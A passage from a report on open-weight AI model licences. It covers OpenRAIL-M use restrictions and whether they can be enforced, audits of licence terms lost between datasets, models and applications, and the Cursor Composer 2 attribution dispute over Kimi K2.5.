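| 3. Patents | Everyone receives a similar patent licence, which ends if they sue someone by claiming that the model infringes a patent. |
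| 4. Redistribution | Anyone who shares the model must include the licence, keep the notices, mark changed files and make the use restrictions an "enforceable provision" of their own terms. |
| 5. Use restrictions | Nobody may use the model for the purposes in Attachment A, and licensees must require their own users to comply. |
| 6. Output | The licensor claims no rights in the output, and the user is accountable for it. |
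| 7. Updates | The licensor may restrict use remotely if someone breaks the terms, and users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. |
| 8–12. Other terms | The licensor gives no trademark rights or warranty and accepts almost no liability. |

Attachment A has 13 entries. They forbid breaking the law, exploiting minors, spreading false information to harm others, misusing personal information, harassment, and impersonating people without their consent. Two entries concern discrimination, and another covers the exploitation of vulnerable groups. Users may not use the model for fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights, for medical advice, or for law enforcement, justice, immigration or asylum processes. They must also label machine-generated content as such.

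The labelling duty turns a transparency principle into a contract term. But developers can remove restrictions when they adapt the licence. The version for the image generator Stable Diffusion omits two of the original 13 restrictions, the labelling duty and the ban on impersonation, although fake pictures of real people are among the most obvious misuses of an image generator.

The ban on medical advice shows that a standard list can rule out a use regardless of its safeguards. If the developer of Hopkins and colleagues' health app built it on a model under OpenRAIL-M, the licence would probably allow a summary that repeated the doctor's words but not one that explained a blood test, even if the developer had tested it thoroughly and a doctor supervised it closely. The same 13 restrictions apply to every model under the unmodified licence, whatever its test results, although the OECD's *BigScience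 OpenRAIL-M License*, an entry in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, describes them as informed by evidence about a model's limits.

OpenRAIL-M also leaves nearly all safety work to users. The provider doesn't have to test the model, correct faults or warn anyone about them, and the warranty clause makes users responsible for deciding whether the model is suitable. The licence therefore addresses misuse, which is part of the OECD's safety principle, but does nothing to ensure that a model works properly in normal use.

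The pass-on clause also leaves it unclear who may enforce the restrictions. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) imagines that BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and a stranger uses the improved version to harass someone. The licence requires the company to include an enforceable ban on harassment in its terms, but it is unclear whether the victim or BigScience could sue the stranger, or whether BigScience could sue the company for doing nothing. Mitchell suggests that a stronger licence would require companies to enforce the restrictions and report suspected breaches to the original developer, and would let victims sue.

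Termination is weaker still, because no clause ends the copyright licence when someone misuses the model, and the grant is "irrevocable". A licensor could argue that the grant never covered the forbidden uses, because it is also "subject to the terms". The right to restrict use remotely does little against a user with a downloaded copy.

### Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Apache 2.0

The large developers wrote their own terms. This table draws mainly on the comparison by Chae and colleagues.

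| Terms | Where the forbidden uses are | Some distinctive terms | Stated response to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 4 licence | Acceptable use policy, part of the licence | Users must disclose known dangers of their system | Termination |
| Google's Gemma terms | Separate policy, part of the terms of use | Ban on sexually explicit content | Restriction of use |
| DeepSeek's licence agreement | Attachment to the licence | Bans on military use and some automated decisions | Restriction of use |
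| Apache 2.0 | None | Users must keep notices and mark changes | None |

All three restrictive sets of terms forbid unlawful, harmful and deceptive uses. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) found that an earlier group of licences shared similar restrictions. They sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 restrictions and found that almost all the licences dealt with discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but only some covered health care or the military.

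Meta's licence gives the licensor the clearest remedy, because Meta can end the permission altogether. It also contains terms that have little to do with safety. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate licence, and developers who train another model on Llama's output must put "Llama" at the start of its name. The Llama 4 policy also restricts who may use the multimodal models, which process images as well as text, by withholding permission from people and companies based in the EU.

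Two of the three companies have since moved towards permissive licences. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025, so its own agreement matters mainly for earlier models. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in April 2026, and the Gemma terms in the table apply to earlier versions. A developer therefore has to check the licence of the exact model version.

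Under Apache 2.0, people who misuse the model keep their copyright licence. They can lose only their patent licence, and only by bringing a patent claim over the model, which also ends the patent licence under OpenRAIL-M. If someone uses an Apache-licensed model for fraud, the law against fraud applies, but the licence adds no restriction of its own.

### The conflict with open source

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the Open Source Definition, which most software developers treat as the test of whether a licence is open source. Under the definition, a licence must not discriminate against people, groups or "fields of endeavor". A licence that forbids medical advice or military use therefore fails the test, as does Meta's licence. Stefano Maffulli, then the Initiative's director, made this objection to Llama 2 within days of its release in July 2023. The Initiative's 2024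 definition of open-source AI also requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission.

The Open Source Initiative applies its rule against use restrictions to bad users too, telling developers who want to keep "evil people" from using their programs that freedom for everyone includes them. The rule also serves a practical purpose by letting anyone combine open-source components without asking a lawyer whether their business falls into a forbidden field, and by stopping developers from using a licence to shut out commercial competitors.

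Supporters of RAIL licences use "open" in a different sense. According to the web page *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, it means that people can use and share the model royalty-free, and can share it on their own terms, provided those terms include the use restrictions. Contractor and colleagues present such licences as a middle way between releasing a model without limits and withholding it. They also expect the licences to change norms among developers, even where nobody sues.

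McDuff and colleagues heard a similar argument when they interviewed four researchers and developers who had released models or software under such licences. The interviewees wanted to share their work but worried about misuse, and they found licences such as Apache 2.0 poorly suited to machine learning. One lacked the legal expertise to write their own terms, and another avoided changing an existing licence because users would struggle to tell the two versions apart.

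That second worry partly supports the Open Source Initiative. If seven licences already contain 22 different restrictions, a product that combines several models may have to satisfy all of them. McDuff and colleagues propose "standardized customization", in which every licence would contain the same core restrictions and developers would add others from a menu, for example for medical models. They designed a generator for these licences, modelled on the one for Creative Commons licences. The generator would reduce differences in wording, but companies would still have to work out whether their product was a forbidden use.

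Behavioural-use licences spread quickly for a time. On Hugging Face, RAIL licences covered 209 model repositories in September 2022, about 1% of those with a licence, and 41,700 in January 2024, or 24%. Much of the growth came from Stable Diffusion and the many models derived from it. Developers of the derived models had to keep the use restrictions, so the count is a poor measure of how many would have chosen them. RAIL licences ranked only fourth by downloads.

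The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, has promoted an approach closer to the Open Source Initiative's. Its 2024 Model Openness Framework grades a release by which components the developer publishes under open licences. The lowest of its three classes requires the weights, the architecture and documents such as a model card. The middle class adds training and testing code, and the highest adds the training data. A model with use restrictions on its weights doesn't qualify, even if it is well documented.

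The foundation followed this in 2025 with OpenMDW, a permissive licence for models that covers their weights, code, data and documents together. Developers had been applying software licences to weights, which are not software in the usual sense. OpenMDW gives permission under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law, so users don't need to know which of these protects which file. People who share the materials must keep the licence and the notices of origin. Users lose their rights under the licence if they sue over the materials, but it doesn't forbid any uses or restrict output.

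RAIL licences prohibit some uses of a model, and a prohibition works only if the licensor has some legal means of imposing it. OpenMDW avoids this problem because it grants permission, which nobody would need if the licensor turned out to have no rights.

### Whether a licensor could enforce the restrictions

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) doubt that most developers have a means of enforcing these restrictions under US law, where a licensor would mainly rely on copyright or contract.

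Copyright would be a stronger basis for these terms than contract because it also binds people who never agreed to them. Henderson and Lemley think it probably doesn't protect model weights. US copyright requires a human author, and although people choose the data and the training method, an automatic process sets the weights. The US Copyright Office compares prompts for an image generator to instructions to a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley see training in much the same way. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are largely a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

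Copyright protects compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that no human can read, so a developer could argue that it protects weights too. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler only translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody writes the weights. Copyright probably covers the software that runs a model, but users can switch to other software. A developer could also argue that the weights contain protected text that the model has memorised, but that argument would be awkward for companies that authors are suing for copying their books.

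*Jacobsen v. Katzer* shows what a licensor loses without copyright. Robert Jacobsen managed a project that released model railway software under an open-source licence. He accused Matthew Katzer's company of copying files into its own product without the credits and notices that the licence required. The lower court saw this as a breach of contract at most. In 2008, a federal appeals court held that the requirements were conditions of the permission to copy, so someone who ignored them could be infringing copyright. An open-source licensor can therefore sue without proving that the other side agreed to a contract, and can ask for an order to stop the copying. As Henderson and Lemley point out, this depends on the licensed material being protected by copyright.

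Even if copyright did protect weights, *Jacobsen v. Katzer* might not be enough to make use restrictions enforceable under copyright. Katzer's company copied and distributed files, both of which copyright controls. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court held that breaking a licence condition is infringement only if it involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. Sharing a model without its licence would fit that test better than downloading it lawfully and then using it to write a defamatory letter.

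Licence terms can be enforceable as a contract even without copyright, but only if users agree to them. US courts generally enforce terms that users accept by clicking a button, but generally not terms that are only posted somewhere on a website. They sometimes enforce terms when a notice near a sign-in button tells users that they accept by continuing. Meta meets the agreement requirement for official Llama downloads by making people accept its terms first.

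A contract binds only those who made it, but people often upload copies of models elsewhere with the terms changed or missing. Someone who downloads such a copy has no agreement with the original developer. The developer may have a claim against the uploader, but the uploader may be anonymous or have no money.

Even a valid contract may be unenforceable, because federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Henderson and Lemley expect this to be a serious problem for terms that forbid using a model's output to train competing models. Bans on impersonation or disinformation are more likely to be enforceable, because they concern harm to people rather than copying itself. US courts disagree about how far the override extends, so the same ban could be enforceable in only some parts of the country.

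The federal law against hacking is not an easy alternative either. Henderson and Lemley discuss a developer that releases an image model with a filter against sexual content, and a user who removes the filter to make sexual images of someone without their consent. The user already had lawful access to the entire model, so removing the filter probably doesn't count as hacking.

### Detecting a breach and going to court

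A licensor must learn of a breach before it can enforce the licence. Contractor and colleagues suggest that licences could require annual audits or regular reports on use. This is realistic for a few business customers, but not for a model that millions of anonymous people can download. A licensor may recognise a model's style in published images, but it cannot see a company running the model on the company's own computers to screen asylum applications.

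Breaches of use restrictions tend to be discovered when the user publishes something. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had described in an academic paper how they adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model for military purposes. Meta replied that its policy forbade such use, but a lawsuit against a foreign army's research institute would have been unlikely to succeed.

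Licences probably have more influence on companies with legal departments. Contractor and colleagues argue that such companies review the terms of the software they use and will obey restrictions to avoid expensive lawsuits. That is plausible, and it means a restriction could work without going to court. But it deters people with a reputation and money to lose, while many of the clauses are aimed at harassers and fraudsters, who have the least reason to read a licence.

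As of early 2025, no court had enforced a use restriction on an AI model. Henderson and Lemley found that developers had suspended some accounts but had never sought damages or a court order over a breach of their terms, even though people were regularly using Stable Diffusion models to make sexual images of others without consent. The cost of suing doesn't fully explain this, because some of these developers are among the largest companies in the world. One reason may be that companies that scrape other people's websites for training data do not want to strengthen the law on website terms.

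No judge has upheld or rejected these licence restrictions, so a developer who relies on one is relying on an untested claim.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid. A statute binds people whether or not they agreed to a licence, and a public authority can enforce it. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued operators of websites that used modified open models to create sexual images of people without their consent. The city relied on California's law against unlawful business practices, so it didn't need to prove that the operators had accepted a licence. Contractor and colleagues' argument that legislation is slow still has some force, but less than it had before the EU AI Act prohibited certain uses.

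Some laws require particular licence terms. Under California's AI Transparency Act, a provider must contractually require its licensees to keep a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. A provider that had released its model under an irrevocable licence would have trouble complying.

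### Apache 2.0 and Qwen's usage policy

Some developers publish an acceptable use policy but release the model under a permissive licence. Chae and colleagues argue that the licence defeats the policy, and their main example is Qwen. Alibaba's usage policy includes restrictions on high-risk uses and protections for minors, but the company releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0.

If a company downloaded a Qwen model and used it in a way that the policy forbids, Alibaba would first have to show that the company knew or should have known of the policy, which is difficult when the documents that came with the model don't mention it. Alibaba would also have to explain why the policy should override a licence that allows any use. Chae and colleagues rely on section 2 of Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights, and section 4, which lists everything people must do when they share the work. Neither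 section mentions a use policy, so Chae and colleagues conclude that there is "no doctrinal room" for one.

The paper also cites section 9 of Apache 2.0 for the idea that nobody has to accept the licence. This seems to be a mistake, because that section concerns people who offer their own warranties or support. The idea resembles section 9 of version 3 of the GPL, another open-source licence. Even without section 9, sections 2 and 4 of Apache 2.0 are enough to support the argument about Qwen.

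Apache 2.0 doesn't prevent two parties from making a separate contract, so "no room" is too strong as a general rule. If Alibaba had required people to accept its policy before downloading the model, it might have had a contract claim against those who broke it, although their copyright licence would have remained intact. But the policy would not have bound anyone who received the model from them, because those people would have had only the Apache licence. Open-weight developers most need terms that bind these later users.

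Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence that would contain the policy. Its main changes are:

- The licence covers a "model" and its "output" in place of source code and compiled code.
- The grant covers intellectual property and "other rights", and not only copyright.
- A model card replaces the notice file, and anyone who shares a modified model must state in the card that they changed it.
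- An acceptable use policy is attached as an exhibit, with Meta's Llama 4 policy as the text.
- The licensor can terminate the licence immediately for a material breach, after which the user must stop using and sharing the model.
- A new section makes clear that the licence gives no rights in the training data.

This would solve the Qwen problem, because anyone who read the licence would find the policy, and anyone who shared the model would have to include both. It would also link the licence to the model card, so removing the card would break a legal condition as well as a custom.

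The draft still calls the grant "irrevocable" even though the licensor can terminate it. The termination section applies "notwithstanding" the grant, so a court could probably reconcile the two, but deleting "irrevocable" would be safer. A more serious error affects people who receive the model inside a finished product. The draft exempts them from the whole section on rights, apparently to spare them a rule about naming new models. That section also contains the grant, so on a literal reading they would have no permission to use the model.

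The broader grant doesn't remove Henderson and Lemley's objection either, because a grant under "other rights" covers only rights the licensor already has. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, the licensor still needs a contract with the user. The revised licence would also fail the Open Source Definition, and its provider might lose the EU's documentation exemption for open models.

Chae and colleagues accept that lawsuits will be rare, since breaches are hard to detect and users live in many jurisdictions, but argue that enforcement doesn't have to depend on courts. Hosting sites could make users acknowledge the policy and the safety information before downloading a model. Users could report misuse, developers with good records could earn badges and more prominent listings, and sites could remove models that people repeatedly misuse.

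These measures are more promising than litigation, and the acknowledgement step would also help create a contract. But they depend on the hosting site's own rules. A site could remove a harmful model whatever its licence, and could require people to accept a policy for an Apache-licensed model too. The special licence mainly adds a standard for the site to apply and a threat that may deter companies.

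Some researchers fear that restrictions will hinder their work. Chae and colleagues reply that clear rules reduce legal uncertainty and that the restrictions would target only specific high-risk uses. They also promise explicit boundaries and "safe harbors", activities that researchers can carry out without legal risk, but the clauses of their licence contain no safe harbour. A researcher who made a model write malware to test its safeguards might breach a ban on malicious code, and the licensor could terminate the licence immediately. A one- or two-sentence exemption for good-faith safety research would answer the objection better than a general assurance.

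## What happens to licence terms when models are reused

A licence can influence people only if they know its terms. When a developer trains a model on someone else's dataset, or builds an application around someone else's model, the original terms reach the next user only if the developer passes them on. Researchers have traced licences from datasets on Hugging Face, through the models trained on them, to applications on GitHub. They found that developers along this chain usually keep permissive licence labels but rarely keep stricter ones.

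### Missing and incorrect labels

Many licence terms are already missing before a model is fine-tuned. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen et al., 2023) traced 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular fine-tuning collections. On GitHub and Hugging Face, more than 70% of the licences were unspecified. Of the Hugging Face labels analysed, 66% put the dataset in a different category of use from the one its author had chosen, often a more permissive one. For example, a label might allow commercial use of data that the author had released only for research.

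The researchers then searched papers, code repositories and dataset pages for the authors' own licence statements, ignoring licences that covered only the accompanying code. This reduced the unspecified share to 30%. Many authors had therefore stated their terms, but not where the next developer would look.

In 2025, Stalnaker and colleagues examined about 760,000 models and 175,000 datasets on Hugging Face. They found no recognisable licence tag on 65.0% of the models and 74.7% of the datasets, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026). Only 15% of the 500 popular models in Chae and colleagues' sample lacked an explicit licence, so missing licences seem to be much more common among models that few people use. Without a licence, the owner keeps all rights by default, and others have no permission to copy or adapt the work.

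### How two licences can conflict

To check whether licence terms survive reuse, researchers need a way to compare licences. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing method that sorts terms into permissions, duties and prohibitions. Two licences conflict if one requires something that the other forbids, and they are compatible if a developer can obey both.

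Suppose a developer wants to combine a model under OpenRAIL-M with existing code. The code might be under the MIT licence or version 3 of the GPL, a copyleft licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the same licence.

| | OpenRAIL-M (model) | GPL version 3 (code) | MIT (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Use, change and share | Use, change and share | Use, change, share and sell |
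| Duties | Impose the use restrictions on later users | Share the whole program, with its source code, under the GPL | Keep the copyright notice and licence text |
| Prohibitions | 13 kinds of use, such as medical advice | Adding further restrictions | None |

If the law treats the model and the GPL code as a single program, the developer cannot comply with both licences. OpenRAIL-M requires the terms for later users to include a ban on medical advice, and the GPL forbids adding one. The developer can avoid this conflict by replacing one of the components, or by keeping them separate enough that each licence covers only its own part.

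The MIT code causes no such conflict, because MIT does not forbid extra restrictions. The developer can release the code under MIT and pass on OpenRAIL-M with the model. But a developer who labelled the whole package MIT would ignore a duty in OpenRAIL-M, even though the two licences are compatible.

### Licences from dataset to application

For the 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues collected the licence information of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face. They then searched GitHub for Python files that mentioned any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. A program examined the structure of each file to confirm that the code ran the model and did not just name it in a comment. This linked 6,999 models to 136,375 repositories. The researchers identified each repository's licences by running ScanCode, a program that recognises licence texts, on its licence and notice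 files.

They checked each link against their own compatibility rules and two older sets, one from the European Commission's licensing assistant and one from an earlier study by Jiang and colleagues.

| Step | Links checked | Violations, new rules | Violations, EU rules | Violations, Jiang and colleagues' rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 79,667 | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to application | 362,424 | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
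| Dataset to application | 204,307 | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

In about 97% of the violations between models and applications, a permissive licence had replaced a more restrictive one. Only 0.4% of AI-specific licences, such as OpenRAIL and Meta's Llama licence, kept their category in the application. The figure was 1.7% for share-alike licences, which require adapted versions to carry the same terms, and 6.7% for non-commercial ones. The figure was highest for copyleft licences, at 25.3%, perhaps because software developers have known the GPL for decades.

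The 35.5% rate depends heavily on one rule. In 109,214 of the 128,568 violations, an application with a permissive licence used a model with an AI-specific one. Without these cases, the rate would be about 5%, close to the result under the EU rules, which were written for ordinary software. Jewitt and colleagues are right that rules for AI models must take account of use restrictions. But the example of OpenRAIL-M and MIT shows that using a model with an AI-specific licence in a permissively licensed application is not always a breach.

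The new rules are part of LicenseRec, a prototype that covers almost 200 standard and AI-specific licence clauses. The researchers started from an existing compatibility table for open-source software, added the official rules for Creative Commons licences, and worked out the duties and bans in AI licences by hand. The program checks a link by looking up the two licences in the combined table.

LicenseRec can also recommend a licence for an application. It lists the licences that each component allows and keeps those that appear on every list. If one model allows licences A, B and C and another allows B, C and D, the program suggests B or C, starting with the one developers use more often. If no licence is on every list, the developer has to replace a component. A typical case is a model trained on non-commercial data, since changing the model's licence does not remove the restriction on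 the data.

The program found at least one acceptable licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications, and for 78.0% of those between datasets and models. Developers could resolve these conflicts in principle, but someone who chose MIT so that anybody could reuse their code may not want a licence that forbids some uses. Jewitt and colleagues compared the program with other software tools, not with lawyers' opinions. The program also relies on the labels it receives, which is a serious weakness if many of them are wrong.

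In *Don't Trust the Label*, a July 2026 follow-up, Jewitt and colleagues examined 232,270 complete chains from dataset to model to application. They call the loss or replacement of terms along the way "license laundering". In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three components had no declared licence. Among the 87,639 fully labelled chains, 37.5% lost at least one category of licence. Permissive terms survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, but every category with stricter obligations survived in less than 7%.

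Applications kept the AI-specific licence of the model they were built on in 4.2% of cases. That is ten times the 2025 figure, but it isn't evidence of improvement because the follow-up study includes only models whose developers declared their training data. Of the 321 applications with a known licence that were built on StarCoder, a model that writes code, 314 did not keep its AI-specific licence.

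Ten percent of the datasets with no declared licence account for 89.5% of the cases in which such a dataset led to a model with a declared licence. ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of images, leads to 1,709 applications. Clear terms for a few dozen datasets might help a great deal, but the people who compiled the datasets may be unable to provide them. ImageNet's creators, for example, do not own the photographs.

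People also attach licences to material they have no right to license. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT label. When authors sued Anthropic over pirated books, a federal court held that training on books was fair use, a US exception to copyright, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. An MIT label would not have protected the company, because the person who attached it had no right to license the books.

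### When a different licence is a breach

The audits compare labels, so they can't show how many applications break a licence. Whether an application does so depends mainly on what its developer distributes. Jewitt and colleagues observe that AI licences commonly require an application to include the model's terms "even if the application's own code is under a different license". A repository that contains MIT-licensed code, a model and a copy of the model's licence may therefore comply fully.

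Many repositories probably contain no model. Developers often write code that names a model on Hugging Face, and the user's computer downloads it from its original page, where the licence should be. But OpenRAIL-M requires licensees to make their own users comply with its restrictions, so a developer who shares only code and doesn't mention the restrictions could still be in breach. The omission is more clearly a breach when the developer runs the model on a server for others, because OpenRAIL-M treats this as distribution.

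The 0.4% is therefore much too low as an estimate of compliance, but it is still evidence that developers don't regularly put a copy of the model's terms in a licence file. ScanCode can detect several licences in one repository, so it would have found far more of these copies if they did.

Licence terms that disappear between dataset and model are weaker evidence of a breach, because it is unsettled whether a trained model counts as an adaptation of its training data, and a developer whose training is fair use may not need the dataset's licence at all. US courts decide fair use case by case. One court rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal research tool on Thomson Reuters material, and another accepted Meta's on the evidence before it. Even after a clear breach, a model's licensor may be unable to enforce the model's use restrictions, for the reasons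 Henderson and Lemley give.

The next user can be misled about licence terms even if no one has broken a licence. For example, the application ai-gradio declares no licence but uses SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a model whose licence prohibits commercial use. Someone who built a paid service on ai-gradio could break the model's terms without seeing any warning in the repository.

### Permissive licences without their text

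Permissive licences ought to be the easiest to pass on, since they mainly require people who share a copy to include the notices and the licence text. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether the required text was there to pass on.

The researchers started with 1.92 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and kept those with at least one like, along with the earlier models they derived from. They then needed to know the training data, which only 7.1% of all models declare. Finally, they searched GitHub for Python code that loaded the remaining models, leaving out repositories without a star, GitHub's equivalent of a like. This produced 124,278 chains, each linking a dataset, a model and an application. In 28,724 of them, all three had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause label.

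The researchers counted a licence text as present if ScanCode matched at least 90% of it, and a copyright notice as present if ScanCode found at least one.

| | Number | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

The licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. Large organisations did no better. The 15 verified organisations with the most followers on Hugging Face, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, had 462 datasets and models in the sample, and only seven had both the licence text and a notice.

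The difference between the two websites probably comes from their design. GitHub developers conventionally put the licence in a separate file at the top of the repository, whereas Hugging Face users can just write "license: mit" in the header of the model card. The table exaggerates the contrast because the researchers identified an application's licence from its files but a dataset's or model's licence from its header, so an application without any licence text was unlikely to enter the sample. The gap is still large in the full set of chains, where 39.8% of applications had no licence file, compared with 93.4% of models and 96.5% of datasets.

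The sample also contains few obscure models and over-represents developers who are careful about disclosure, since everyone in it had declared their training data or built on a model whose developer had. The researchers avoid extending their results to the rest of Hugging Face, because they do not know whether developers who disclose more also handle licences better.

Jewitt and colleagues argue that without the licence text, the scope of the permission is unclear and reuse may fall back under ordinary copyright. This seems too pessimistic when the model's owner chose the label. The licence conditions bind people who share copies, not the owner, and an owner who had publicly labelled a model "MIT" would have trouble suing someone for relying on that label. In practice, a user can look up the standard MIT wording but needs the owner to say whose name belongs in the copyright notice. The legal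 risk is greater when the uploader has adapted someone else's model, because the uploader had to keep the original notice and may not have done so.

The researchers also took the few datasets and models that had both a licence text and a notice, and checked whether the same notice appeared in what developers had built from them. Developers had kept the notice in 16 of the 58 links from these datasets to models (27.59%) and in 121 of the 2,104 links from these models to applications (5.75%).

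The first percentage is given to two decimal places, but it is far less precise than that. Even if the 58 links were a random sample, the true rate could be from about 18% to 40%. The second percentage is based on many more links, but an application that only causes the user's computer to download the model doesn't share a copy and may not have to include a notice. The search also looked for the same wording, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, so it would have missed developers who credited the model in their own words.

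Credit is the least that these licences require, and it takes a developer only a few lines of text. If so few applications include even that, objecting to the restrictive terms is probably not the main reason developers leave them out. Many may never think of a model's licence as something they have to pass on.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

The audits cover public repositories, but companies also build closed products on open-weight models. On 19 March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, released its Composer 2 model. The launch post, *Introducing Composer 2*, credits the model's improvement to "our first continued pretraining run", meaning further training of an existing model on a large amount of data. The post doesn't name the existing model.

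A developer who posts as Fynn found the model's name within hours. VentureBeat reported that Fynn routed the tool's traffic through a program that displayed the requests, and saw a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under the MIT licence with one added sentence, which a user of the forum Hacker News quoted in full. The sentence requires a company to "prominently display" the name "Kimi K2.5" in the user interface of any commercial product or service that uses the model and has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The requirement also covers products that use derivative works of the model.

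Cursor had too few users to reach the first threshold. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) put its daily users at more than one million. But *Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI’s Kimi 2.5* (Çelebi, 2026) put the company's reported revenue above $2 billion a year. That is about $167 million a month, more than eight times the second threshold.

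Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, confirmed on 20 March that Composer 2 had started from an open model. He said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into that base, and that Cursor was following the licence. The Decoder reported that the commercial licence came through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, said that not mentioning Kimi in the launch post was "a miss" and promised to do so for the next model.

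Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. It said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation, and called the arrangement with Fireworks "an authorized commercial partnership".

Later that month, Cursor's research team named Kimi K2.5 in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) and said it chose the model after tests that included coding knowledge. In the company's summary, *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush thanked the team behind Kimi. Cursor also kept its promise about the next model by stating on its product page, *Composer*, that Composer 2.5 is built on Kimi K2.5.

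It is unclear whether Cursor ever broke the licence. If the public licence applied, the company seems to have been required to display a credit in the product's user interface, and a credit in a technical report would not meet that requirement. If Moonshot had agreed different terms with Fireworks, Cursor may not have had to display a credit. Moonshot said the use was authorised but didn't mention the display requirement. VentureBeat concluded that the use was commercially licensed but that Cursor may not have met the attribution requirement at first.

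When the clause first appeared with Kimi K2, Maffulli (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked an Open Source Initiative mailing list about it, noting that some people thought it incompatible with the Open Source Definition. In the same discussion, Duan (2025) wondered whether it would cover a company that only used Kimi to clean the training data for another model, and how anyone would count monthly users when the licence lets recipients license the model to others. Composer 2 was an easier case because Cursor had trained it directly from Kimi's weights and had revenue far above the limit.

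The display duty is also much easier to check than a ban on harassment or medical advice, since anyone can look at the screen. But people would have no reason to look unless they knew that the product contained Kimi. Fynn found out because Cursor had left the name in its traffic. This kind of inspection had been blocked for the previous Composer model, and Cursor soon blocked it again. An audit of GitHub would not have found the connection, because the model runs on servers that outsiders cannot examine.

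Moonshot has since added a term that depends less on luck. According to Willison (2026), its licence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, requires companies that sell access to hosted models to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if their revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Moonshot will then know who these hosts are and have a contract with each of them. But Moonshot's terms will still bind the hosts' customers only if the hosts pass those terms on.

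## Tracing training data and model ancestry

Fynn found Composer 2's parent because Cursor had left the parent's name in the tool's traffic. Without such a clue, people who want to reconstruct a model's lineage (the chain of datasets and earlier models behind it) have to rely on the records its makers kept, or on tests that compare its behaviour with that of other models.

### What a record has to contain

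Each step in a lineage needs a record of five things: the data and how the developer processed them, the parent model, the type of modification, the version of each component, and who did the work. This invented lineage has six components:

| Component | Made from | Step | Made by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatientTalk, version 1 | Posts on health forums | Collection | A research group |
| Base | PatientTalk version 1 and web pages | Training | A large company |
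| Medic | Base and hospital notes | Fine-tuning | A university |
| Medic-mini | Medic | Compression, to fit on a laptop | A hobbyist |
| Notes app | Medic-mini | Integration into a product | A start-up |
| Helper | Answers written by Medic | Training on another model's output | A second start-up |

Suppose the research group withdraws PatientTalk because some posts contain other people's medical records. With complete records, an investigator can follow the links forward and find all five components that depend on it. If the hobbyist never named Medic as the parent of Medic-mini, the investigator will miss Medic-mini and the notes app, even though the start-up recorded its own step correctly. If the large company never named PatientTalk, the investigator will find none of the five.

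Records of versions and processing steps help prevent false alarms. The research group may have removed the medical records in version 2, or the company may have filtered them out before training. Without those details, nobody can tell whether Base needs retraining. The investigator also needs to know whom to contact, which is hard to find out if the hobbyist used a pseudonym.

In December 2023, the German non-profit LAION took its image dataset LAION-5B offline after Stanford researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse images in it. By then, developers had trained Stable Diffusion on part of the dataset, and other people had built many more models on Stable Diffusion.

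### The EU's training-data summary

Article 53 requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers every stage of training, but not documents that a model only retrieves when answering a question. The required detail depends on where the data came from.

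| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones, a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it used any, and the type, such as text or images |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites it crawled | Names and behaviour of its crawlers, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
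| Users of its products | Whether it used their data, the type, and which products the data came from |
| Output of other AI models | Names of general-purpose models on the market, information about any others |

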